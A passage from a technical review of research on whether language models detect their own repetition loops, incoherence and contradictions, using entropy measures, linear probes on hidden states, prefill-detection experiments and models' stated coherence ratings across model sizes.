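| Conditional entropy | Spread of next-token probabilities | Untested | No | Untested |
| Zipf coefficient | Word frequencies | Yes | Untested | No |
| Heaps coefficient | Growth of vocabulary | Yes | Untested | No |
| Rep-N | Repeated word sequences | Yes | No | No |
| Distinct-N | Share of different word sequences | Yes | No | No |
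| Self-BLEU | Overlap between a model's outputs | Yes | No | Untested |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to a reference text | No | Yes | Untested |
| MAUVE | Similarity to a body of human writing | No | Yes | Untested |
| Correlation dimension | Full next-token distributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table is a schematic summary, not the result of running every measure on the same texts. One of the measures, correlation dimension, is the researchers' own proposal. They rate perplexity as unable to detect repetition, but in their measurements it fell sharply for repetitive answers and rose slightly for incoherent ones. Perplexity was also well below normal for bland answers, at 4.24, so a test that flags very predictable text might flag bland answers as well as repetitive ones.

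To calculate correlation dimension, the researchers take the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position and treat them as one point in a space with many dimensions. Two points are close together when the model predicts much the same continuation at both positions. If $S(\varepsilon)$ is the share of pairs of points less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the correlation dimension $d$ describes how that share shrinks as the distance gets smaller:

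$$S(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{d}\quad\text{as }\varepsilon\to 0$$

Halving the distance leaves a quarter of the close pairs when $d=2$, but only one in 64 when $d=6$. A loop keeps returning to almost the same points, so many pairs remain close even at small distances and $d$ is low. Articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy averaged 6.27, and explicitly repetitive text averaged 1.83. Among the answers GPT-4o wrote for the researchers, normal text averaged 5.04, bland text 4.51, incoherent text 3.96 and repetitive text 3.80.

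Every fault in that experiment lowered the score, but the researchers also report that randomly shuffled words usually score above 10. Like perplexity, correlation dimension would therefore need two cut-offs, an upper one to catch scrambled text and a lower one to catch fluent but incoherent answers.

An advantage of correlation dimension for comparing models of different sizes is that it changes little between them on normal text. The encyclopedia articles averaged 5.88 under Qwen2.5-0.5B and 6.32 under Qwen2.5-32B. However, the researchers scored the bad answers only with Falcon3-10B, which had not written any of them. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether larger models separate good text from bad more clearly, or whether a model separates the two in its own writing.

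### Lower entropy on the model's own text

A model's entropy may also depend on who wrote the text it is reading. G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this with sensible answers in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They reasoned that a model in pretraining only predicts text it cannot influence, whereas an assistant's output becomes its next input, so a post-trained model might respond differently to text it has written itself.

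Five post-trained models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-67B, Yi-1.5-34B and Gemma-2-27B) answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. The researchers then gave each model all the answers, including its own, as if it had written them in the assistant's turn, and recorded its entropy at every token. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This result depends on the match between writer and reader, because if one model had simply written more predictable prose, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

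When the researchers repeated the test with the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B, the post-trained version's answers no longer stood out. In the post-trained model, the gap shrank but remained when the answers appeared in the user's turn or without any chat formatting.

The same paper reports a much larger difference, but most of it may have nothing to do with authorship. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (the unit of entropy when calculated with natural logarithms) on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. These texts differ in subject matter, style and formatting as well as author, and web pages are varied while an assistant's answers are fairly uniform. Only the comparison between models' answers to the same questions isolates how the model responds to its own text.

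None of the answers was broken, so even that gap does not show that a model recognises nonsense. The gap also could not be used directly to detect a loop, because repetition lowers entropy whoever wrote the text. A model might have lower entropy on another model's loop than on its own good prose. A test would have to compare a model's own loops with similar loops from other models.

### The effect of size and training

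G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with two or three post-trained models in each of four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, the entropy gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers was near zero, and sometimes slightly reversed. It grew with each size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. This is equivalent to the largest models having roughly 10 to 33 percent fewer equally probable options on their own text than on other models' text.

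This is the clearest size trend so far in anything resembling self-recognition, but size may not be the cause. Small and large models also differ in their post-training. The comparison texts could matter too, because they came from the same five models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, at every size tested. A 2-billion-parameter model's answers were therefore compared only with those of much larger models. If the larger models' answers were more polished and easier to predict, they could have hidden a slight tendency of the small model to assign higher probability to its own answers. A fairer test would also include answers by other 2-billion-parameter models.

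The researchers separated training from size with OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers have released versions from several stages of training:

| Stage | What the training adds | Entropy on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting general text | No clear difference from other models' text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
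| Direct preference optimisation | Favouring the better of two answers | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | Solving tasks whose answers a program can check | Gap widens further, mostly outside the assistant's turn |

With the size fixed at 32 billion parameters, training alone produced a clear gap where there had been none. A large parameter count is therefore not enough to produce the gap, and the trend across size classes could partly reflect better post-training in the larger models. The OLMo-3 results do not show whether a 2-billion-parameter model would develop the same gap after the same training stages.

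The gap's early appearance is also surprising, because the first two post-training stages do not require the model to practise on its own fresh output. G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade as one possible explanation: training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its answers contain fewer surprising tokens, which lowers its entropy further. They do not claim to have established this.

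When the researchers instructed all five models to write as pirates or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the gap does not depend entirely on the assistant's usual voice. Llama-3.1-70B's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read in its default assistant style.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

The cascade requires a link between the surprisal of one token and the model's entropy at the next. G. and Lindsey measured this link by giving Llama-3.1-70B a fixed piece of text, adding a single token, and recording how the entropy changed. They repeated this with tokens from twenty different ranks in the model's distribution, from the most probable token to much less probable ones.

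Let $H$ be the entropy before the token, $S$ the token's surprisal, and $H'$ the entropy afterwards. Their results roughly follow a straight line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Since $H$ is also the average surprisal, $S-H$ measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. With invented values of $H=2$, $a=0.1$ and $\beta=0$, a token with a surprisal of 4, twice the expected value, raises the entropy by 10 percent, to 2.2. A token with a surprisal of 2 leaves the entropy unchanged.

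The slope $a$ was similar for the pretrained and post-trained models reading web text and for the post-trained model at the start of a chat answer. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat the entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Part of this drop may arise because all 20 chat examples stopped just before the answer began, and the first word of an answer may narrow down what can follow more than a word in the middle of a web page does.

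The relation also predicts how entropy changes during sampling. At temperature 1, tokens are on average exactly as surprising as expected, so entropy should stay level when $\beta$ is near zero. Lower temperatures favour probable tokens, which should reduce entropy, while higher temperatures produce more surprising tokens, which should raise it. G. and Lindsey found this pattern in the pretrained Llama-3.1-70B when it continued web text.

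This result is more relevant to nonsense than the authorship gap is. As a high temperature produces strange tokens, the model's predictions become more spread out, which makes the next token likely to be stranger still. At a low temperature, each predictable token narrows the next prediction. The model's distributions therefore do react to text that is going wrong, but this reaction would tend to make both scrambled text and loops worse. It is unknown whether small models react less strongly, because the researchers measured the relation only at 70 billion parameters.

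They also tested whether a trace of surprisal in the model's hidden states helps to cause the change. They grouped hidden states by the surprisal of the latest token and averaged each group. Then they used activation steering, adding a vector to the hidden states as the model ran, to push them towards one of these averages. Steering towards high surprisal raised the entropy of the next prediction and steering towards low surprisal reduced it, even though the text had not changed.

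The same method had almost no effect with hidden states grouped by entropy. Across target values from 0 to 0.93 nats, steering changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. A researcher could estimate entropy from the hidden states, but the directions that encoded it had little influence on the model's output, unlike the directions that encoded surprise. The comparison is inexact because the two steering experiments used different layers and strengths.

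### Reporting a prefill uses a different mechanism

A model may have low entropy on its own text and still be unable to report having written it. G. and Lindsey studied such reports by prefilling the start of an answer. In each pair of prompts they used, one left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and the other named it, such as a request to describe haggis. The post-trained Llama-3.1-70B answered each open prompt 50 times and chose the same topic much more often than the pretrained version did. This suggests that the topic was largely fixed before the post-trained model wrote its first word.

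A prefill such as "Haggis is" fits the prompt about haggis but may conflict with the topic the model would have chosen after the open prompt. In all eight subject areas, the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt. The pretrained model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had not yet settled on a topic and the prefill narrowed the options.

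The researchers then told the post-trained model that there was a 50 percent chance of a prefill, and asked it to answer the question and give a verdict. For the detailed test, they selected five subject areas in which the model reliably detected short prefills. It gave the verdict "prefilled" probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 in those areas. These figures do not describe its accuracy on prefills in general, because the areas were selected for reliable detection.

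While a model writes, it stores the results of its computations for each token and uses them to process later tokens. To find out where the verdict came from, the researchers replaced the stored results for "Think of a food" with those for the prompt about haggis, leaving the text and the stored results for the answer unchanged. The prefill now matched the stored question, and the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse change could make the model wrongly report a prefill in all eight areas, though not at every point where they tried it.

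The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the question when it gives a verdict, instead of relying on a conclusion it reached while writing. The researchers also split the change made by the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions encoding surprise and entropy did not alter the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

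In this model, the internal response to surprise and the explicit report rely on different mechanisms. If the same is true for nonsense, a large model's entropy could change sharply in response to its own broken text without the model being any better at reporting that the text is broken. G. and Lindsey tested these reports only in Llama-3.1-70B and only on sensible text, so their results don't show whether the mechanisms are also separate in smaller models.

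## What can be read from hidden states

Next-token probabilities give little warning of a loop, but hidden states contain much more information, and several research groups have trained linear probes on them to detect loops. The probes score very well, but it is less clear what they are detecting and whether the model itself uses it.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states and labels each one, for example 1 if it comes from a loop and 0 if it comes from normal text. If $h$ is a hidden state made up of $d$ numbers, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

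$$s(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on new hidden states. Because a linear probe can only weigh and add its inputs, its success suggests that the information was already easy to extract from the hidden states. A large neural network used as the probe might have computed the information itself.

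Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts at a chosen cut-off, and it can mislead when loops are rare. In tests by De Negri and colleagues, about 3 percent of Apertus's answers degenerated, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 97 percent of the time. Many studies therefore also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen loop gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal passage. Suppose two loops score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal passages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loop scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

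### A probe for repeated chunks

Xie and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from each reasoning model they studied and split them into chunks at the blank lines. A separate, small model converted each chunk into a vector representing its meaning. They labelled a chunk as repeated if its vector had a similarity of at least 0.99 to that of any of the previous 100 chunks.

They then looked for the first unbroken run of repeated chunks and took its start as the onset of the loop. They labelled every chunk before the onset "normal" and every chunk after it "looping", including chunks that repeated nothing. They did this because most of the later text was repetition, which made the onset a sensible place to stop the model.

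The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the blank line that ended each chunk. Xie and colleagues trained one probe per model and tested it on four other sets of questions: school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), the 2025 AIME, and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation:

| Questions | Accuracy, temperature 0 | AUROC, temperature 0 | Accuracy, temperature 0.6 | AUROC, temperature 0.6 |
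|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7% | 0.99 | 91.4% | 0.96 |
| MATH-500 | 92.3% | 0.96 | 88.1% | 0.95 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.8% | 0.96 | 78.0% | 0.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 93.5% | 0.98 | 93.8% | 0.97 |

The relabelling makes these figures harder to interpret. The next table shows the share of chunks after the onset that were actually repeats. Before the onset, the share was at most about 17 percent.

| Questions | 1.5B, temperature 0 | 7B, temperature 0 | 1.5B, temperature 0.6 | 7B, temperature 0.6 |
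|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| MATH-500 | 95% | 90% | 51% | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 99% | 82% | 60% | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 97% | 96% | 94% | 43% |

At temperature 0, both models kept repeating themselves. At 0.6, the larger model repeated itself much less after the onset than the smaller one. It may have left its loops more often, or a few similar lines may have triggered the onset rule in answers that were never stuck. Either way, many chunks labelled "looping" were not repeats. On GPQA-Diamond, 57 percent of them were not, yet the probe's AUROC was 0.97. If the test labels followed the same rule as the training labels, the probe must have responded to something besides close repetition, perhaps looser repetition or the length of the answer so far.

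Xie and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model. When two consecutive chunks of at least 10 tokens scored above 0.5, or five shorter ones did, their software cut off the answer. It then added the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and gave the model a fixed number of tokens, usually 4,000, to finish. At temperature 0, this shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond answers by 54 percent, while accuracy fell from 45 to 42 percent. At temperature 0.6, it shortened answers by 3 to 20 percent, depending on the questions, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

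When the software cut answers off without letting the model continue, accuracy on GSM8K at temperature 0.6 fell from 90 to 78 percent. On at least 11 percent of the questions, therefore, the software stopped the model before it would have reached a correct answer. In those cases, either the alarm was false or the model could have left the loop without help.

### Signs before the wording repeats

Duan and colleagues got even higher scores with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. Their linear probes distinguished looping from normal hidden states with more than 99 percent accuracy, for both sentence loops and digit loops. More flexible classifiers did no better.

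One reason may be that the hidden states inside a loop become almost identical. The researchers compared the hidden states at the same word in successive repetitions, such as the "But" at the start of a repeated sentence. As the loop went on, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, rose to almost 1. A probe trained on some repetitions of a loop would easily classify the rest of that loop. A strict test therefore has to keep each answer entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

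The period before the wording repeats is more informative. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states in each sentence, grouped similar sentences into 200 clusters, and traced the model's path from one cluster to the next. In the examples they plotted, the path began cycling through the same clusters while the wording was still changing. Sentences in these clusters included "Wait, let me think differently" and, from Qwen3-8B, "I'm stuck."

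To turn this into a warning, they kept a running total of the probe's output:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

Here $x_i$ is the output for sentence $i$ before its conversion to a score between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the average for normal text. With $r=0.5$ and outputs of 0.2, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5, the totals after each sentence are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. One odd sentence has little effect, but several in a row raise the total, and an alarm goes off if it stays above a threshold.

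Across eight models, this method gave a warning before 64 to 76 percent of sentence loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal answers. Some of the early warnings were therefore probably due to chance, since an alarm at a random point in a long answer can easily come before a loop.

### Position, length and type of prompt

Loops tend to come late in long answers, so a probe could score well just by tracking position. Labelling every chunk after a loop starts as looping makes this easier, because no normal chunk can then follow a looping one in the same answer.

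In an example from Xie and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model had trouble adding 6270 and 3737. At chunk 209, it wrote that adding step by step had given 9997, and the probe's score was close to zero. A nearly identical sentence at chunk 255 scored 0.00004, and a similar one at chunk 430 scored 1.000. The researchers attribute the increase to accumulated repetition, but a probe that tracked position could produce the same pattern.

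De Negri and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. Their linear probes and their simple length-limit rule both had AUROCs of at least 0.99. In Apertus and Llama 3.1, loops typically began after the point where a normal answer would have ended. The probes also flagged more tokens in normal answers as those answers got longer. Length therefore probably explains part of the probes' success.

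Answer length does not seem to account for all of the probe's early warning. With false alarms again limited to about 5 percent, the probe's first alarm came before the loop in 66 percent of detected cases for Apertus and 59 percent for Llama, compared with 25 and 34 percent for randomly placed alarms. De Negri and colleagues also trained probes together with small changes to a copy of the model. On Apertus, these probes flagged looping answers long before the onset more often than they flagged normal answers at any of the first 2,048 positions, which is hard to explain by length alone.

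The warnings were less reliable in other tests. For Mistral, only 26 percent of first alarms came before the loop, and the median alarm was 108 tokens late. When the questions came from sources absent from the training data, the share for Llama fell to 20 percent. Because the signal depends this much on the type of question, it is weak evidence of a general ability to recognise loops.

The type of prompt can also give a detector an unintended clue. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used attention instead of hidden states. Attention determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. Their classifier used the trend in attention to the prompt, the similarity of attention to words that appear in both prompt and answer, and the logarithm of the answer's length. It sorted answers into direct answering, useful reflection,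 excessive reflection and looping, with about 90 percent accuracy across five models.

Most of the loops came from prompts designed to cause trouble. Recur prompts ask the model to explain why a given answer is right or wrong, LoopLLM prompts contain strings that provoke repetition, and others leave out information needed for the solution. The table shows the average token at which repetition began, and at which the combined probability of excessive reflection and looping reached two levels:

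| Prompt | Repetition begins | Probability reaches 0.5 | Probability reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recur | 994 | 75 | 1,911 |
| LoopLLM | 2,141 | 997 | 2,461 |
| Missing information | 4,447 | 450 | 1,599 |

Zhang and colleagues note that normal answers involving reflection averaged more than 1,500 tokens, so the 0.5 alarms came too early for length alone to explain them. However, an alarm after 75 tokens may mean that the classifier had identified the type of prompt. GLM-4.7-Flash never looped on the Recur prompts, yet the classifier put all its answers to them in the excessive-reflection category. Zhang and colleagues think the classifier had detected excessive reflection that did not turn into a loop. One answer supports this, as the model kept questioning a calculation it had already got right. But a classifier that had learned to recognise Recur prompts would also put all the answers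 in that category.

### Whether "self-aware" is the right word

The title of Xie and colleagues' paper describes the models as repeating themselves "self-knowingly". Their probe shows that the hidden states contain information related to the loop while the model is looping. This is unsurprising, because hidden states encode the text so far, and a text with forty copies of a sentence differs from one without them. The hidden states of another model reading the same answer might contain the same information.

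The information also does not stop the loop, since both models kept repeating themselves at temperature 0. Duan and colleagues suggest a reason. Attention in the models they studied goes mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent 128. Once the recent tokens are all repeats, they attract more and more attention and make the same continuation even more likely. A model could therefore encode that it is repeating itself while a stronger process keeps the repetition going.

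Sentences such as "I'm stuck" are not necessarily better evidence of self-awareness, because written doubts may help to cause the loop. Duan and colleagues found that reflective words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and drew more attention, just before sentence loops. Text from outside can be more effective at ending a loop. When the researchers inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer" into digit loops, models finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 58 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model.

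Control tasks can show what a probe has learned. The researcher trains the same type of probe on the same hidden states, but with labels unrelated to nonsense. Randomly shuffled labels show how well the probe can do by chance or by memorising examples. Labels for position, such as whether a chunk comes after the 300th, show how easily it can detect length from the hidden states. The researcher can then test the original probe on looping and normal chunks from the same positions in answers of similar length. If it still distinguishes them, the hidden states encode more about the loop than its position, though the model may not be using that information.

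Finding out whether the model uses it takes a causal intervention, which changes the hidden states while the model is writing. For example, a researcher could remove the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If loops then lasted longer, the model had probably been using this information to end them. If they ended sooner, the direction had been helping to sustain the loop and should not be called "recognition". If nothing changed, the information was readable but had little effect, as G. and Lindsey found when they steered hidden states along the directions that encoded entropy. A similar test would remove features linked to self-correction and check whether the model recovered less often.

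Any disturbance might break a loop, so the researcher also needs to try random changes of the same size. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) includes this comparison, with five matched random interventions for each model.

In the attention study, Zhang and colleagues shifted attention towards the pattern seen in normal answers. The average loop rate across five models fell from 37 to 27 percent, and accuracy on normal questions rose slightly. This suggests that abnormal attention helps to sustain loops. However, a different steering method reduced looping slightly more in the one model where they compared the two, so the benefit may not depend on correcting these particular patterns. Neither result shows that a model uses knowledge of its own loop, so the current evidence better supports calling loops detectable than calling models self-aware.

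### Comparing probes across sizes

None of these loop studies compares model sizes under equal conditions. The closest is Duan and colleagues' early-warning test on three DeepSeek distillations:

| Parameters | Loops detected early | False alarms | Average lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 74% | 24% | 1,664 |
| 14 billion | 76% | 28% | 1,865 |
| 32 billion | 72% | 30% | 1,306 |

There is no sign that larger models give a clearer signal, but the test could easily have missed a difference. It used at least 50 looping answers per model, and with only 50, chance alone could shift a detection rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also tuned the alarm separately for each model and tested each one on its own loops.

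Xie and colleagues give no accuracy or AUROC for their 1.5-billion-parameter model or for the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation. The evidence that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's probe worked about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model's is only indirect. On GPQA-Diamond, cutting answers short reduced the share of repeated tokens from 63 to 5 percent in the smaller model and from 62 to 4 percent in the larger one, but a probe that cut answers too early could produce equally low figures. They report in the appendix accuracies of 78 to 88 percent for Qwen3-8B, mostly below those of the 7-billion-parameter distillation, so model family matters as well as size. The gap between Mistral and the other two models in De Negri and colleagues' study also suggests that family matters, since all three have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

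Li and Kim (2026) did find a clear size trend for grammar in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They applied the same simple probe to the last layer of 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested it on 67 sets of sentences, with errors such as "These dogs likes to jump." A probe succeeded on a set if it clearly beat probes trained with shuffled labels. The success rate was 13 percent for Pythia-14M and 94 percent for Qwen3-14B.

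In a further experiment, parameter count accounted for 52 percent of the variation in success between models at the word where the error became clear, and 59 percent at the end of the sentence. Probes at the word just before the error did not detect it, as expected. Li and Kim also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points in any model, so the probes were not just measuring surprisal.

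Larger models may therefore encode scrambled grammar more clearly. But the researchers, not the models, supplied the sentences, many of which had a single small error. The result also provides little evidence about loops, whose sentences are usually grammatical, or about contradictions. Researchers can train probes for contradictions on texts with planted conflicts. Other classifiers use internal states to predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it is nonsense.

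Probe scores are also hard to compare between models whose hidden states differ in width. Each hidden state contains 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter one. A linear probe can fit any set of labels on $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, unless the points are specially arranged, so the smaller model's probe could memorise 1,537 arbitrary labels and the larger model's 3,585. The wider probe is more likely to learn accidental patterns when there are few training examples, and when there are many it can draw on more real information, including information about position.

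The choice of layer also affects the results. For Apertus, De Negri and colleagues found that AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of the 256 tokens before a loop that were flagged was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. Comparing only the last layers of two models could therefore favour one of them for reasons unrelated to size. A fairer comparison would use the same texts and the same number of training examples, choose each model's layer on separate data, and subtract the score on a control task. It would also compress the hidden states to the same width, and report the uncompressed results in case compression removes more of the signal from the larger model.

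## What models say when asked, compared with their internal signals

A model's hidden states can contain a clear sign that a text is nonsense even when the model, if asked, rates the text as fine. The study of contradictory short stories by de Langis and colleagues comes closest to testing this across model sizes. They measured internal signals and stated judgments on the same texts, in a small and a large model from each of two families.

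### One contradiction, measured several ways

The study used 25 pairs of stories. In one pair, Tim puts on old, faded jeans before going out. In the incoherent version he is going to a formal restaurant, while nothing in the coherent version makes the jeans unsuitable. The opening, the sentence about the jeans and the ending are the same in both versions, so any difference in a model's response must come from the one passage that differs.

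The researchers trained one linear probe on hidden states from the end of the contradictory sentence and another on those from the end of the story. They kept both versions of each story in the same data split so that a probe could not score well by memorising the story. They also measured the perplexity of the contradictory sentence and asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 prompts that differed in wording, punctuation and spacing. The table shows how accurately each measure separated coherent from incoherent stories, where chance is 0.5.

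| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the story's end | Perplexity | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.880 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.942 | 0.817 | 0.880 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.707 |

The probes did better in the larger models at both points, and the signal faded more in the small ones. Even so, a small model may still have access to the information at the end. De Langis and colleagues point out that it could use attention to reach the hidden state at the contradictory sentence, without copying that state forward to the last token.

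Stated judgments improved with size in Llama but not in Qwen. The average ratings give a different picture of Qwen:

| Model | Coherent stories | Incoherent stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 |

Each difference given here is one average rating minus the other. The differences printed in the paper, such as 0.00 and 1.66 for the two Llama models, do not match its own averages. By those averages, the larger model in each family better separates coherent from incoherent stories. Qwen 7B's accuracy of 0.720 is hard to reconcile with average ratings that differ by 0.02, unless the model rated most incoherent stories slightly lower than coherent ones and a few much higher. Even Llama 70B gave the incoherent stories an average of 4.61, on the coherent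 side of the scale's midpoint. Asking a true-or-false question did not produce better judgments.

The comparison favours the internal measures, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the models detect much more than they report. The researchers knew which sentence contained the contradiction and applied the probe and the perplexity score only there. They had also trained the probe on labelled examples. The model had to find the problem somewhere in a whole story. This harder task probably explains part of the gap between 0.942 and 0.765 in Llama 70B.

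The internal signal may also track surprise rather than incoherence. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both surprising and inconsistent, and the study had no stories with surprising but consistent events to separate the two. Contradictions raised perplexity, a measure of surprise, more in larger models. In the 18 pairs from psychology experiments, the contradiction multiplied the sentence's average perplexity by 1.6 to 1.7 in Llama 8B and by 1.9 to 2.0 in Llama 70B. In Qwen, the factor rose with model size from about 1.5 to between 1.9 and 2.2.

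De Langis and colleagues also report that models are more sensitive to contradictions of a setting, like the jeans, than to contradictions of a character trait, like the cheeseburger. Human reading times showed no such difference. Most of the effect in perplexity disappears when one compares ratios, because the sentences about settings were more surprising even in the coherent stories. But the probes were also more sensitive to contradictions of a setting, so the finding does not rest on perplexity alone.

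Two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters complicate the size comparison. The stated ratings of a DeepSeek distillation of Llama 8B were near chance, at 0.517. Qwen3-8B rated coherent stories 1.17 points higher than incoherent ones, a wider gap than that of Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning also raised false alarms, such as calling it odd that a character exercised both before and after his walks.

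With only 25 pairs, chance could shift an accuracy near 0.7 by about 18 percentage points in either direction, so Qwen's small decline is no evidence of a real drop, and even Llama's rise is uncertain. The researchers also compressed each parameter of the two large models to 4 bits to fit the models on their hardware, which may have made those models look worse than they are. In addition, the test used stories that the models had not written themselves.

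### Harder stories, and stories that models wrote

A larger test of stated judgments supports the size trend. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) took a fact from the first act of a published short story and had a language model rewrite the story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, creating a contradiction. Human readers confirmed that each contradiction was real. The final set had 207 flawed stories and 207 sound ones, so guessing scores 0.50.

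| Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | GPT-4o | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.57 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 |

Undergraduate English majors scored 0.76 on a sample of the stories. The larger model in each pair did better, though the models date from 2024 and the companies have not published the sizes of the commercial ones. On stories averaging 2,700 words, Llama 70B fell to 0.53 and the best model tested, OpenAI's o1, reached only 0.61. More reasoning helped little. The highest effort setting raised o3-mini's accuracy on the shorter stories from 0.55 to 0.63 but made it worse at identifying the contradictory sentences.

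On a second score in the same study, a model gets credit for accepting a sound story as error-free or for finding the right sentences in a flawed one. A program that always answers "no error" gets 0.50. The small Llama 8B model got 0.10, so it must have reported errors in at least 80 percent of the sound stories. A test with only flawed stories would have missed these false alarms and made the model look excellent at detecting errors.

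Ahuja and colleagues' stories were still mostly human writing. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write long stories from 2,000 prompts and used o4-mini to find contradictions in them. Larger models did not always make fewer contradictions. Qwen3-32B made 0.54 per 10,000 words and Qwen3-235B made 0.56. In two smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, contradictions tended to occur where the model's entropy was higher than usual.

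The raised entropy is an internal signal in the model's own nonsense, but it may not be a reaction to that nonsense. A difficult passage could raise the entropy first and then lead the model to contradict itself. The experiment also did not ask the models to judge their own stories, so we can't compare this signal with what they would say.

### Asking for the probability that an answer is true

Researchers have studied stated judgments far more on factual questions than on nonsense. A common method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A new prompt then shows it the question with its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The researcher does not need the model to write anything, only the probabilities of the two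 letters:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B a probability of 0.18, then P(True) is 0.75. This number comes from next-token probabilities, but it belongs with stated judgments because it measures how the model would reply to a question about its answer. It is separate from the probability the model gave the answer itself while writing it.

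P(True) can be judged on calibration and on ranking. It is calibrated if, for example, answers rated 0.75 are right 75 percent of the time. It ranks well if right answers generally get higher values than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A model that rates every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated if many of its answers are wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, coding and passage completion. Larger models were better at evaluating their own answers on almost every task. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Calibration improved when the prompt included twenty worked examples, and also when the model was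 shown several of its own alternative answers before being asked about one of them.

These older models, whatever their size, found it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A small model judging its own answers therefore has an easier task than a large model judging its own, just as nonsense is easier for a model to detect when it consists of crude loops. This difference still affects how to read newer comparisons.

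### Self-assessment in newer models

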